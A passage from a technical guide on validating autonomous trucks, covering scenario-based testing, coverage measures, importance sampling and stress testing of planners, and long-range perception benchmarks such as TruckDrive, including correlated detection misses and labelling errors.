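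Finally, 29 crashes is a small sample. Even if they were drawn at random from the dangerous situations on the route, a system that fails in one in ten such situations would pass all 29 about 5% of the time.

### From a sentence to a runnable test

A crash type such as "vehicle stopped ahead" is too general to run as a test, so engineers make it specific in stages, using a scheme from PEGASUS, a project on testing automated driving. *Declarative Scenario-based Testing with RoadLogic* (2026) lists four levels: functional, abstract, logical and concrete. The abstract level, which many engineers leave out, restates the description in a form that a computer can process.

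| Level | Contents | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Functional | A description in words | At night, a truck approaches an unlit car stopped in its lane |
| Logical | Factors and the range of each, ideally with how often each value occurs | Truck at 50 to 65 mph; car first visible at 150 to 400 m; road dry or wet |
| Concrete | One value for every factor | Truck at 65 mph; car first visible at 280 m; dry road |

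ISO 34502 builds a safety evaluation process around such scenarios. According to BSI's *Road vehicles test scenarios for automated driving systems*, its guidance applies to limited-access highways and excludes misuse and cybersecurity. That suits interstate trucking, but the surface streets between a terminal and the highway need separate treatment. A later standard, ISO 34505, rates scenarios by frequency, criticality and complexity. *Road vehicles — Test scenarios for automated driving systems* explains that it also specifies what a test case must contain, including its objective, inputs, steps, platform and expected result. For the stopped car, the expected result might be that the truck commands braking by 240 metres and stops at least 15 metres short.

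Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, show the whole procedure for a car that cuts in. They extracted 11,701 cut-ins from recorded traffic and described each by the distance and relative speed when the other car began to move over. For each combination, they calculated how hard the vehicle under test would have to brake and compared this with how hard human drivers had braked. They dropped trivial and impossible cases, then picked 36 concrete cases from the rest, with more from the riskier region. They ran each case three times and counted a collision in any run as a failure.

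A truck developer could reuse this method but not its numbers, because a loaded truck brakes less sharply than a car, so some cases that are hard for a car are impossible for a truck. The method also assumes that a vehicle that passes one case will probably pass similar ones, which is riskier to assume for a neural network than for a conventional controller.

A test that begins when the other car starts to move over also cannot show whether the truck should have left more room beforehand, but longer simulations of continuous traffic can.

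### Why combinations explode

Suppose a team describes the stopped-car scenario with six factors, each with two values: day or night, silver or black car, dry or wet road, straight or curved road, free or occupied left lane, and empty or loaded trailer. That makes 2⁶ = 64 combinations, which are easy to run. With five values for each factor, there are 15,625. With twelve factors and five values each, there are about 244 million, and at one minute per simulation a single computer would need more than 460 years to run them all.

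Pairwise testing is a common way to shorten the list. The team chooses tests so that every value of each factor appears at least once with every value of each other factor. Six factors form 15 pairs, and each pair has four combinations of values, so there are 60 combinations to cover. Six tests are enough:

| Test | Light | Car | Road surface | Road shape | Left lane | Trailer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
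| 1 | Day | Silver | Dry | Straight | Free | Empty |
| 2 | Night | Black | Dry | Curved | Occupied | Empty |
| 3 | Night | Silver | Wet | Straight | Occupied | Empty |
| 4 | Night | Silver | Wet | Curved | Free | Loaded |
| 5 | Day | Black | Wet | Straight | Free | Loaded |
| 6 | Day | Black | Dry | Curved | Occupied | Loaded |

Pairwise testing works well when one or two factors cause a failure. If the truck brakes too late whenever the road is wet and the trailer is loaded, tests 4 and 5 will reveal it.

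But no test in the table has a black car at night on a wet road. This is among the most dangerous combinations, because the car is hard to detect and the truck needs longer to stop. A team could truthfully report 100% pairwise coverage without ever testing this combination. The six factors have 160 three-way combinations and each test covers 20, so six tests can cover at most 120. The remedy is to add the combinations that engineers have physical reasons to think are dangerous, and to use three-way coverage for the factors that affect perception and braking.

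A coverage score also depends on which factors the team listed and how finely it divided them. "Wet" may include both drizzle and heavy spray, and leaving out a factor, such as the angle of the stopped car, does not lower the score. *A Graph-based Framework for Coverage Analysis in Autonomous Driving* (2026) repeats the criticism that combinatorial methods lack a systematic way to determine meaningful coverage. Simulated mileage is no better as a measure. *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems* (2026) argues that it has no technical value unless the developer explains how simulated miles correspond to real ones.

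Some teams measure how much of the program their tests run. *SafePlanner* (Kim, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested the planner of Baidu Apollo, an open-source Level 4 system, and its tests ran 83.63% of the planner's functions and 63.22% of its decision outcomes. This measure is useful for a planner written as explicit rules but gives little information about a neural network, which has no branches to count. Teams that report coverage therefore need to state what they counted, how they chose the categories and how often each category occurs in the ODD.

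### Estimating how often a rare crash happens

Testing a range of situations shows where the truck fails but not how often. To estimate the crash rate, engineers can simulate ordinary traffic many times and count the crashes. If the probability of a crash is *p* per run, *n* runs produce an expected *np* crashes, and the typical relative error of the estimate is about 1/√(*np*). A 10% error therefore requires about 100 crashes, or 10 million runs if *p* is 1 in 100,000.

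With fewer runs, the estimate is usually useless. With 10,000 runs, the chance of seeing no crash is 90%, which would give an estimate of zero. *Safe Start* (2026), on decisions under extreme risk, makes this point by measuring the error relative to the true probability. An estimate of zero may be off by only 0.00001 in absolute terms, but its relative error is 100%.

Importance sampling reduces the number of runs by making dangerous situations more common in the simulator and then correcting for this. *Importance Sampling for Event Discovery via Guesswork* (2026) gives the standard estimator:

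*p̂* = (1/*N*) × Σ *I*(*xᵢ*) × *P*(*xᵢ*)/*q*(*xᵢ*)

Here *xᵢ* is one simulated run and *N* is the number of runs. *I* is 1 if the run ends in a crash and 0 otherwise. *P* is the probability of that run in ordinary traffic, and *q* is its probability in the altered simulator. The weight *P*/*q* scales each crash back down to its natural frequency.

Suppose that a hard cut-in, with a short gap and sudden braking, happens in 1 of 10,000 ordinary runs. The truck crashes in 10% of these and in no other runs, so the true crash probability is 1 in 100,000. The engineers do not know this probability, but they suspect that cut-ins are dangerous, so they put one in half of all runs. Each crash then has a weight of 0.0001/0.5 = 0.0002. In 2,000 runs there are about 1,000 cut-ins and 100 crashes, and the estimate is 100 × 0.0002/2,000 = 0.00001, which matches the true probability. The relative error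 is about 10%, which would take 10 million ordinary runs to achieve.

The saving depends on knowing how common cut-ins are. If they happen in 1 of 2,000 runs on this route, the true crash probability is five times the estimate of 1 in 100,000. More runs would make the team more confident in the estimate without correcting it. The remedy is to measure *P* on the actual route and report how the result changes across the plausible range of *P*.

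The method can also miss dangers that the engineers did not suspect. Suppose the truck also crashes in 1 of every 20,000 runs without a cut-in, because it misreads a certain trailer. The total crash probability is then about 6 in 100,000. Only 1,000 of the 2,000 runs have no cut-in, so there is a 95% chance that the team never sees this crash and underestimates the risk sixfold. If the crash does appear, it has a weight of about 2 and raises the estimate to about 1 in 1,000. A sudden jump like this suggests that the altered simulator produces an important kind of crash too rarely.

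### Letting software look for the failures

In a busy traffic scene, engineers cannot write out every dangerous move that vehicles might make. Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, trained a neural network to choose the moves. Most of the simulated vehicles followed a model of normal driving. At selected moments, the network made a vehicle perform a hostile move, such as cutting in, with a learned probability. The researchers discarded the 99.3% of time steps with no immediate danger because they were not useful for training the network.

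On a two-lane highway, simulated normal traffic produced 1.58 crashes per 10 million runs. The hostile traffic produced 3.21 crashes per 1,000 runs, which the weights converted back into a rate for normal traffic. Reaching a set precision took about 91,000 runs with hostile traffic, compared with 190 million with normal traffic. Feng and colleagues call the result unbiased, meaning that it agrees on average with their simulation of normal traffic. How well it matches an actual highway depends on how realistic that simulation is.

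Part II of the study by Liu and colleagues, a later test from the same University of Michigan research group, simulated normal traffic with 2.93 crashes per million miles, compared with 3.00 in Michigan's crash records. The researchers had adjusted the rate of simulated human errors to fit crash statistics, so this match is weaker evidence of realism than it looks. They also had no real data to check the simulation's traffic density and speeds.

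The vehicle under test ran Autoware, an open-source driving system, on simulated city streets. About 3,500 runs gave an estimate of 3.01 crashes per 1,000 miles, roughly 1,000 times the human rate. The tests also exposed faults that nobody had been looking for. For example, the car became permanently stuck at one small roundabout if another vehicle edged in at a particular position, a problem that Autoware's developers later fixed. The researchers fed the software the true positions of other vehicles, so the estimate excludes crashes caused by perception errors.

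Warner, Eddy and colleagues (2026) ran a similar search on Torc's truck planner in *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles*. They simulated a car cutting in front of the truck and added errors to the position that the planner received for that car. In 2,000 runs with random errors, the truck never crashed. That result alone is compatible with a crash rate as high as about 1 in 700 runs.

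The researchers then used adaptive stress testing, in which a learning program chooses the errors step by step. The program scores higher when the truck crashes and when the errors are likely. After training, it caused collisions in 94.6% of 300 runs. A second method trained a diffusion model, the type of network behind many image generators, to produce errors that bring the vehicles close together. It caused nine collisions in 300 runs, but its errors were much more likely and more varied. Adaptive stress testing had largely settled on one pattern, a weakness known as mode collapse.

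The 94.6% result shows which errors the planner cannot tolerate, so that engineers can change the planner or tighten the perception requirement. It is not a crash rate, because the program was designed to cause crashes. Both methods assume random errors whose typical size along the road is 1 metre plus 2% of the distance. Warner and colleagues treat this as an upper limit on the error allowed from the sensors. A real perception system may make other kinds of error, such as losing the car completely for two seconds.

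Evaluators must also decide which of the collisions were the planner's fault. Warner and colleagues classed four of the nine as unavoidable because avoiding them would have required braking harder than 7 m/s². The loaded truck in Lascurain's tests braked at an average of only about 5.2 m/s² on dry concrete, so some of the five collisions that Warner and colleagues attributed to the planner may also have been unavoidable.

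Hostile simulated traffic can also be unrealistically hostile. *Human Behavior-Informed Crash Scenario Generation with Real-World Crash Priors* (2026) argues that existing simulations often leave out the emergency response, when a human driver notices the danger and brakes or swerves, so the simulated driver keeps coming. The proposed system, CrashSim, uses records of real crashes to guide how the simulated drivers behave. Engineers who leave out the emergency response may spend months making a truck cautious about unrealistic driver behavior.

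Many failures may have only a few causes. Kim and colleagues ran 20,635 tests on Apollo and found 520 hazardous behaviours, which they traced to 15 root causes. They patched four of these, and the corresponding failures disappeared. The number of new causes found per thousand tests is therefore a better guide than the number of failures to when a search is yielding little new information.

### Estimating what nobody has seen

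A search can only explore the kinds of situation that its simulator can produce. Road data can give a rough idea of how much is missing. The Good-Turing estimate, which I. J. Good published in 1953 and credited to Alan Turing, uses the number of event types that have appeared exactly once:

chance that the next event is of a new type ≈ (types seen once) / (all events recorded)

Suppose a fleet has recorded 60,000 events, such as cut-ins, stopped vehicles and debris, and sorted them into types. Twelve types have appeared only once, for example a loose horse or a boat that fell off its trailer. The estimated probability that the next event will be of a new type is 12/60,000 = 0.0002, or about one in 5,000.

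If one event is removed from the record at random, there is a 12/60,000 chance that it is one of the twelve singletons, in which case its type no longer appears in the record. The next event on the road should be about as likely to be of a new type, as long as it comes from the same mix of driving. With only twelve singletons, an error of 30% or more in either direction is normal.

The estimate depends on how the team sorts the events. If they file the horse under "animal" with hundreds of deer, it is no longer a singleton and the estimate falls. If they treat every event as unique, the estimate rises to 1. The team should therefore fix the categories before counting, and put events that require different responses from the truck in separate categories.

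The estimate also assumes that events are independent and that conditions stay the same. If ten trucks pass the same fallen boat, the encounters count as ten events and that type of event no longer looks rare, so analysts need to merge such repeats. A record from Texas in summer is of little use for predicting events on a new route in New Mexico in winter. The record also omits any event that neither the truck nor the safety driver noticed.

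Even a small estimate sets a demanding requirement. If a truck has one recorded event every 10 miles, it will have 10 million events in 100 million miles. With a probability of 0.0002 that any one event is of a type missing from the original record, about 2,000 of them would be. If the company accepts one collision over that distance, the truck has to handle at least 1,999 of those 2,000 safely, even if it never collides in a familiar situation.

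## Testing perception at highway distances

A truck can avoid only the objects that perception reports. In the example of the unlit car on the interstate, the requirement was that perception report the car by the time the truck is 250 metres away in 99% of encounters, and that no more than 1 car in 20,000 remain unreported at 180 metres. Published benchmarks instead measure the average quality of a detector's output over thousands of separate frames, each a single camera image or lidar sweep. To know whether a truck meets the requirement, a developer has to work out its performance per encounter from these frame scores.

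### Scoring a detector

For each frame, a detector produces a list of boxes, each with a position, a size, a class such as "car", and a confidence between 0 and 1. A scoring program compares these with boxes drawn by human labellers, which requires a rule for deciding when two boxes match.

One common rule for matching a detected box to the true box uses intersection over union (IoU), the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. Seen from above, a car is about 4.5 metres long and 1.8 metres wide. If the detector places it one metre too far down the road, the IoU is 3.5/5.5, or 0.64. If it places the car one metre to the side, the IoU is 0.8/2.8, or 0.29. With a pass mark of 0.5, only the first box matches. Another rule accepts a box whose centre is close enough to the true centre. Khoche and colleagues use limits of 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 metres and average the four results.

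Precision is the share of the detector's boxes that match a label, and recall is the share of labelled objects that the detector found. Suppose a test set has 100 labelled vehicles and the detector reports 90 boxes, of which 80 match. Its precision is 89% and its recall is 80%. If engineers lower the confidence threshold, the detector might report 150 boxes, of which 92 match. Recall rises to 92%, but precision falls to 61%.

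Average precision (AP) combines a detector's results at all confidence thresholds. The program ranks the boxes by confidence, goes down the list, and averages the precision over every level of recall. If there are three cars and the ranked boxes are right, wrong and right, precision is 1 when the detector has found one car and 2/3 when it has found two. It never finds the third car, which counts as 0, so the AP is (1 + 2/3 + 0)/3, or about 0.56. Mean average precision (mAP) is the mean of the AP over all object classes.

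A detector can find more than half the objects and still have an mAP of 0.5, because strict matching can lower the score a great deal, especially for distant objects, which are small in the image. A three-pixel sideways error reduces the IoU of a box 100 pixels wide to 0.94, but it reduces that of a box 10 pixels wide to 0.54. The detector on a truck also runs at one confidence threshold, so engineers need its recall and false-alarm rate at that threshold, and two detectors with the same AP can differ on both.

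### What a single average hides

Khoche and colleagues, who work partly at the truck maker Scania, tested a lidar detector on Argoverse 2, a public dataset of city driving. Its average precision (AP) for vehicles was 71.5 out of 100 overall, but it varied greatly with distance.

| Distance | Vehicle AP |
|---|---|
| 0–50 m | 89.0 |
| 50–100 m | 61.7 |
| 100–150 m | 29.2 |
| 150–200 m | 13.9 |
| 200–250 m | 3.6 |

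The overall figure is high because nearly 86% of the labelled objects lie within 100 metres and only about 3% lie beyond 150. Adding artificial lidar points derived from camera images raised the score to 6.0 in the last band, where a truck needs to detect a stopped car.

Rare classes cause a similar problem. In *Self-Supervised Sparse Sensor Fusion for Long Range Perception*, Palladin, Brucker and colleagues (2025) trained a detector on highway data from a truck. People made up 0.48% of the labelled objects, with 2,448 labels, compared with 157 for bikes and nearly 195,000 for passenger cars. If a team pools all objects into one recall figure, people hardly affect it. If the team averages recall over classes instead, people count as much as cars, but their score depends on a few recordings and may change a lot with a different sample.

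An average score can also hide poor performance in some light conditions. About 10% of the sequences in *TruckDrive*, the highway dataset from Torc and Princeton University, were recorded at night. A detector that finds 95% of vehicles by day and 60% at night would score about 92% on that mix, but it would find only about 78% on a truck that does half its driving at night. In *R4D*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2022) at Waymo trained on daytime images and tested on night ones, which is a useful check of how much a model depends on having seen the conditions before.

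Standard scores also don't depend on whether an object is in the truck's path. Suppose a test set has 1,000 distant vehicles, of which 10 are stopped in the truck's lane. A detector that misses all 10 and finds the other 990 has a recall of 99%. Testers should therefore report recall separately for stationary objects in the lane, broken down by distance and lighting conditions.

### TruckDrive and the other datasets

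Most public driving datasets come from cars in cities and label objects only out to about 100 metres or less. TruckDrive lists the useful range of each dataset.

| Dataset | Frames with human labels | Range of 3D labels |
|---|---|---|
| KITTI | 15,000 | 70 m |
| nuScenes | 40,000 | 100 m |
| Waymo Open Dataset (perception) | 230,000 | 100 m |
| Argoverse 2 | 150,000 | 250 m |
| MAN TruckScenes | 30,000 | 226 m |
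| TruckDrive | 165,000 | 400 m |

The German truck maker MAN helped to produce MAN TruckScenes, a dataset recorded from a truck. According to *QSRadar* (2026), which describes a detector that combines cameras and radar, the dataset tests detection at long range, when the trailer blocks the view, and in complicated freight terminals.

TruckDrive covers highways in much more depth. Its data come from a semi-truck with seven long-range lidars that also measure speed, three short-range lidars, ten radars and between 11 and 15 eight-megapixel cameras. The dataset contains 3,828 sequences of 15 to 25 seconds, selected from two years of driving in eight American states. Most were recorded on highways, at speeds of up to 130 km/h. Of the 475,000 synchronised samples, 165,000 are labelled. The 3D boxes, which give an object's position and size in the real world, extend to 400 metres. The 2D boxes,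 which only outline an object in the image, extend to 1,000 metres.

Existing models were then trained on 140,000 of the labelled frames and tested on the other 25,000. The table gives the mAP of three 3D detectors, in percent.

| Model | Sensors | 0–50 m | 50–150 m | 150–250 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Far3D | Cameras | 35.5 | 11.1 | 0.3 |
| TransFusion-L | Lidar | 30.1 | 22.3 | 22.3 |
| BEVFusion | Cameras and lidar | 32.3 | 22.8 | 22.7 |

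The paper's main finding is that leading models lose between 31% and 99% of their performance on 3D tasks beyond 150 metres, compared with the first 50 metres. The 99% loss is Far3D's. The paper gives 31% for BEVFusion, although the scores in its table work out at 30%, and TransFusion-L lost only 26%. The score of 4DMOS, a model that identifies which lidar points belong to moving objects, fell by 83%, from 32.1 to 5.6. This matters because a truck has to distinguish a stopped car from a moving one.

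The two models with lidar scored only about 30% even in the nearest band. Their scores fell by between a quarter and a third in the second band and hardly changed in the third. The test stopped at 250 metres, although the labels continue to 400, so it does not cover the 350 metres that a truck may need for a lane change.

The models were trained on TruckDrive's own data, so unfamiliar scenes do not explain the losses. The TruckDrive paper attributes much of the loss to the models' design. Many of them build a grid of the road as seen from above, and extending such a grid from 100 to 250 metres requires more than six times as many cells. Researchers must either use more computing power or make the cells coarser, which blurs small objects. Camera-based models could run only on images shrunk threefold. Distance estimates also worsened with range. The average error of one stereo-camera method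 grew from 2.5 metres in the nearest band to 20 metres at 150 to 250 metres, which is more than the 15-metre stopping margin in the example requirement.

Newer work has improved on these results. Palladin and colleagues, from the same two institutions, keep only the occupied cells of the grid. On an earlier highway dataset, their model detected objects up to 250 metres away with an mAP of 52.6, against 41.6 for the next best model, but they do not break this figure down by distance. *Telescope* (Ewen, Rivkin and colleagues, 2026) addresses the small size of distant objects in the image. Its model locates them in a shrunken copy of the picture, then magnifies that part of the full picture before searching it. On TruckDrive, it reached an mAP of 0.326 beyond 250 metres, compared with 0.185 for the best earlier model. Within 50 metres, it scored 0.608, while the same model without magnification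 scored 0.692.

Scores from different papers are hard to compare, even on the same data. DINO, a 2D detector, has an overall mAP of 37.8% in the TruckDrive paper and 22.2% in the Telescope paper, presumably because the two teams set up the training differently. This gap is larger than many of the improvements such papers report.

These are research models, not the software that drives commercial trucks, and Ewen and colleagues warn that the results do not guarantee real-world performance. The closest public look at a developer's own work is SpotNet, from Foucard and colleagues at Aurora. On Aurora's private data, it had an AP for vehicles of 72.3 at 100 to 200 metres and 65.5 at 400 to 500. For pedestrians and other vulnerable road users, the AP fell from 55.5 at 100 to 200 metres to 29.3 at 300 to 400, where labels were sparse. A detection needed an IoU of only 0.1 to match, so a car could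 be placed more than three and a half metres too far away, or almost a metre and a half to the side, and still count. SpotNet also used a single image and a tenth of a second of lidar data, whereas a truck combines evidence over time. Neither the low scores on TruckDrive nor SpotNet's higher ones therefore establish whether commercial trucks can reliably detect a car at 200 metres.

### From frames to encounters

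A truck approaching a stopped car gets many chances to detect it, but the miss rate per frame does not alone determine the chance of missing the car repeatedly. Suppose the detector runs ten times a second and misses the car in 5% of frames. If the misses are independent, the chance of missing it in ten frames in a row is 0.05¹⁰, or about 1 in 10 trillion. If they are fully correlated, a detector that misses the car once misses it every time, and the chance is 5%.

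Real detectors fall somewhere in between. Suppose 1% of stopped cars are very hard to see and the detector misses them in 95% of frames, while it misses the others in about 4%. The average is still 5%. The chance of missing a hard car ten frames in a row is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%, so the detector misses about 1 car in 170 for a whole second. A truck at 65 mph takes 2.4 seconds to get from 250 to 180 metres, which gives the detector 24 frames, but it still misses about 1 car in 340 in all of them, nearly 60 times the rate that the example requirement allows.

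Engineers should therefore count encounters instead of frames. For each stopped car, they record the distance from which perception reported it continuously in the correct lane. If the system detects the car at 290 metres, loses it at 270 and detects it again at 210, they record 210 metres. To meet the two pass marks, at least 99% of encounters must have a recorded distance longer than 250 metres, and almost all must have one longer than 180 metres.

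Testing the second mark takes a lot of data. To show with 95% confidence that the miss rate is below 1 in 20,000, a team needs about 60,000 encounters without a miss. If trucks meet a stopped vehicle in their own lane once every 10,000 miles, that amounts to 600 million miles of driving. Vehicles parked on the shoulder are much more common and look similar from 250 metres, so they can stand in for most of these encounters. A separate test is needed to check whether the truck assigns a vehicle to the correct lane.

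Some researchers have tried to calculate the safety of a whole trip from errors at each step. In *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy*, Peper, Miao and colleagues (2025) estimate a range for perception's error rate in each situation, then calculate the highest probability of an unsafe trip within those ranges. To account for differences between test and road conditions, they also estimate how likely it is that the error rates in a new environment fall within the same ranges. So far they have applied the method only to a synthetic route-following task and a simulated toy car climbing a hill. The method also draws a new error at each step, so it would underestimate the risk from a car that perception keeps missing, unless the model tracked what kind of car was ahead.

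### Why misses come together

Successive frames show nearly the same scene. Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021), in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help*, assume that frames less than a metre apart are strongly correlated and that little correlation remains after 10 metres. That may be reasonable on a city street, but on a highway, a car 300 metres away looks only about 3% larger after the truck has travelled 10 metres, and its paint, its angle and the darkness around it are the same. If the detector missed the car because it was trained on few images of black cars at night, it will probably miss it again.

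Two detectors can also miss the same car. Gottschalk and colleagues trained pairs of networks to recognise handwritten letters and small photographs, then measured the correlation between their errors, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means they always err together. The correlation was between 0.71 and 0.74 for networks trained on the same data, and giving them different designs or starting weights made almost no difference. Training them on separate data lowered it to between 0.57 and 0.66.

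If two detectors each miss a fraction *p* of objects and their misses have a correlation of *ρ*, both miss the same object with a probability of about *ρp* + *p*². In the earlier example, a camera and a lidar each miss 1 car in 100 and both miss about 1 in 900, which corresponds to a correlation of 0.1. With a correlation of 0.6, both would miss about 1 in 160, so the second detector would reduce the misses by less than half.

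Gottschalk and colleagues also found that proving independence saves little testing. Showing that the correlation is low enough for a joint miss rate of 1 in 10,000 takes about 27,000 test cases, compared with about 30,000 for testing the pair directly. The figures of 0.6 and 0.7 do not apply directly to a camera and a lidar, because the test images were very simple and the two sensors measure different things. When the researchers gave networks different views of the same 3D digits, to roughly imitate different sensors, the correlation fell, but not enough to provide the benefit of true independence.

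*On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017) takes the opposite view and proposes building separate sensing systems on different technologies. It accepts that fog, rain and snow affect both cameras and lidar, but argues that they cause different mistakes, since the camera may miss an object while the lidar may detect one that is not there. Misses by the two would then be roughly independent. The argument is plausible for bad weather but weaker for a black car at night, which both sensors may miss. The camera and lidar networks may also share training data, so if labellers rarely marked overturned trailers, neither network will have learned to recognise one.

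*Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) notes that software that delays or freezes data before it is combined can also affect all the sensors at once. If a single network takes in all the sensor data, as in designs like Kodiak's, engineers have no separate detectors to compare and have to test the network as one unit, unless a second system checks the result.

A truck can also check its sensors against each other while it drives. *A Method for the Runtime Validation of AI-based Environment Perception* (2024) describes a monitor that looks for disagreements between the outputs of a camera system and a lidar system. The monitor catches objects that only one system detects, and each disagreement gives the developer a new test case. It cannot catch an object, such as a black car, that both systems have missed.

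### Weighing errors by their effect on the truck

Planning-aware scores try to separate perception errors that cause a crash from those that do not change what the truck does. One of the earliest, in *Learning to Evaluate Perception Models Using Planner-Centric Metrics* (2020), measures how much the planner's chosen path changes when it is given the detector's list of objects instead of the true list.

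The size of the change can have a physical meaning, such as how much harder the truck has to brake. Suppose the brakes take hold half a second after the planner commands braking, and the truck has to stop 15 metres short of the car. If the planner commands braking at 240 metres with the true list, the truck has to brake at 2.0 m/s². If the detector's list delays the command until 190 metres, the truck has to brake at 2.6 m/s². A delay until 150 metres raises this to 3.5 m/s², which exceeds the 3 m/s² on which the hard limit is based. Missing a car on the opposite carriageway does not change the braking required.

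*Revisiting 3D Object Detection From an Egocentric Perspective* (2021) raises two objections to the 2020 score. The score may change drastically with a different planner, and it is hard to interpret because it is a statistical distance between two sets of predictions. Expressing the error as extra braking makes it easier to interpret, but the result still depends on the planner. If the planner is already moving left, missing a car in the right lane won't add any braking, but it might with the next version of the planner. Developers therefore also need to count missed encounters.

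A simpler approach keeps the usual scoring but treats dangerous errors more strictly. *Rethink 3D Object Detection from Physical World* (2025) proposes a version of average precision that rejects a box if it places the object's nearest surface too far away by more than a set margin. This is the right distinction for a truck. If a car is 250 metres away, the truck brakes slightly early when perception places the car at 230 metres, but uses up its 15-metre margin and hits the car when perception places it at 270 and keeps that error. Both errors are 8% of the distance, so both would have passed the test by Li and colleagues, where a 10% error was one of the limits. Even with that tolerance, only 62.3% of vehicles between 80 and 300 metres away passed.

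Some perception scores from city driving give too little weight to the distant objects that can matter most to a truck on a highway. *On Offline Evaluation of 3D Object Detection for Autonomous Driving* (2023) describes one that weights each object by the inverse of its distance, on the grounds that close objects matter more to a car. A stopped vehicle at 250 metres gets one-fifth of the weight of a vehicle at 50 metres, even though on a highway the stopped vehicle may be the only one that requires any action.

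### Debris, people on the road and unusual loads

A detector may have little information about small debris at highway distances. TruckDrive's standard cameras have about 73 pixels per degree, so a strip of tyre tread one metre wide and 30 centimetres high is about 17 pixels wide and 5 high at 250 metres. Many models need the image reduced threefold, which leaves the strip at about 6 by 2 pixels. Each long-range lidar has about 100 scan lines over 30 degrees of height. If the lines are evenly spaced, they are 1.3 metres apart at 250 metres, and the strip can lie entirely between two of them. Several lidars and repeated sweeps fill some of the gaps. For small debris, it is more realistic to set a shorter detection distance and require the truck to slow down, change lanes or, if the object is harmless, drive over it.

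Test scores for debris are hard to interpret without knowing what the class contains. TruckDrive's category for road obstructions includes lost cargo and potholes, but also traffic cones, which are designed to be easy to see. A detector could therefore score well on the category and still miss most tyres. Telescope's mAP for debris was 0.397, the lowest of its six classes.

The requirement to report any sizeable object in the lane, whatever its class, matches the definition of an obstacle in *What Demands Attention in Urban Street Scenes?* (2025). Testers can check whether a system meets this requirement by using objects absent from its training data, such as a ladder or a mattress, and scoring only whether perception reports something solid in the lane. *Spotting the Unexpected (STU)* (2025) provides lidar recordings for such tests.

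A person lying in the lane is about as low as a piece of shed tyre tread, and there are almost no real recordings of people lying in the road. A good overall score for detecting pedestrians is little evidence that the system will detect such a person, because nearly all the people in the test set will have been standing or walking. Testers need to collect separate examples, mostly staged on closed tracks, and report the result for them separately.

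A detector can miss part of an unusual load and still pass an IoU test. Suppose the vehicle ahead is 20 metres long and carries a windmill blade that sticks out 10 metres behind it. A box drawn around the vehicle alone covers 20 of the 30 metres, so the IoU is 0.67 and the box counts as a match, but the truck would overestimate the gap ahead by 10 metres. Measuring the error at the nearest surface reveals the 10-metre error.

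### False alarms and dirty sensors

The 2017 paper on safe self-driving cars uses "ghost" to mean an object that perception reports but that does not exist. Precision is a poor guide to how often ghosts will cause unnecessary braking, because it depends on how many real objects the test set contains. Human labellers chose many of TruckDrive's sequences for their complicated interactions, but most highway driving is uneventful, and ghosts can appear over many more miles of it.

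The useful measure is the number of false alarms in the truck's lane per thousand miles. At 65 mph, a truck processes about 550 frames per mile at ten frames a second, so one false detection in every 10,000 frames would mean one every 18 miles. Engineers can require an object to appear in five successive frames before the truck brakes, which delays every real detection by 0.4 seconds, or 12 metres of travel. This removes random flickers but not false alarms that persist through all five frames, such as those caused by a cloud of steam or a misread overhead sign. To measure the rate, a team can run the software over thousands of miles of ordinary recorded driving and review every case in which it would have braked for something the human driver ignored.

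Dirt on a sensor reduces its detection distance but may not cause an obvious failure. A tester can smear mud on part of a lens, or add the same effect to recorded data, and measure how far the detection distance falls at each level of dirt. These measurements show how much the truck should slow down and when it should stop driving. The most dangerous faults are those the truck does not notice. For example, a camera that freezes for half a second still delivers a clear picture, but at 29 m/s the truck has moved 14.5 metres since it was taken. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* argues that combining sensors is not enough and that the truck needs dedicated software to detect faults. It warns especially about outside disturbances that combine with wear or a shifted sensor, because the symptoms can resemble ordinary clutter.

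### Errors in the labels

A test of a detector is only as accurate as the labels it uses. At long range, labellers need help from software, which introduces its own errors. In TruckDrive, people drew the first boxes, a 2D detector added objects they had missed, and a program adjusted the boxes so that each vehicle moved in a physically plausible way. If both the people and the 2D detector overlooked a dark car, it has no label. The model under test is then not penalized for missing it, even though the cars most likely to be unlabelled are the ones that matter most for safety.

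Labelled distances can also be wrong. Beyond the reliable range of lidar, Ewen and colleagues estimated distance from an object's height in the image and the average height of its class. If the average car is 1.6 metres high, a sports car 1.2 metres high at 250 metres is labelled as 333 metres away and counted in the wrong distance band.

When the requirement is at most 1 miss in 20,000 encounters, labelling errors can outnumber real misses. If 0.5% of labels are wrong, 20,000 encounters contain about 100 wrong labels, so someone has to review every apparent miss by hand. Missing labels are harder to find. One remedy is to label each encounter backwards. A car that is hardly visible at 300 metres is obvious at 50, so the labeller marks it there and follows it back through the recording to the moment it first came into view.

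### Building a regression suite from road events

A perception regression suite is a set of recorded events on which engineers test every new software version to check that it has not become worse. Most events come from the road, such as a late detection, a takeover by a safety driver, or a disagreement between the camera and the lidar.

For each event, the team saves the raw sensor data as well as the old software's object list, because the new version has to process the data from the beginning. Labellers mark the true objects, and engineers then write the expected result, such as "report the trailer in the right lane by 250 metres and keep reporting it until the truck has passed". They also add similar events from other places and times, so that the suite tests the type of problem and not just one particular trailer.

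The most damaging mistake is to train the software on its test recordings. If engineers find that it misses an overturned trailer and add that recording to the training data, the new version will pass the test, but perhaps only because it has memorized that trailer. The team should reserve some events of each type for testing only. Training and test recordings should also come from different places and dates, since two trucks passing the same trailer an hour apart produce almost the same recording.

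Engineers should compare the old and new versions event by event as well as by total failures. If the old version fails 60 of 4,000 events and the new one fails 45, the new version may have fixed 27 events and broken 12 that used to pass. Someone should look at all 12 before release, particularly if several involve motorcycles or people. Engineers should also record the detection distance for each event. A drop from 290 to 255 metres still meets the 250-metre threshold, but if it happens across many events, the next version may fail.

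A suite becomes less useful when the sensors change. Recordings from one lidar do not show what a new lidar with a different range and scan pattern would have measured, so a developer that moves to a new generation of trucks has to record many events again or convert the old data by simulation. The suite also contains only problems that somebody noticed, so teams need to search ordinary recordings for objects that the perception system missed, using more powerful software that would be too slow to run on a truck.

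## Testing the planner

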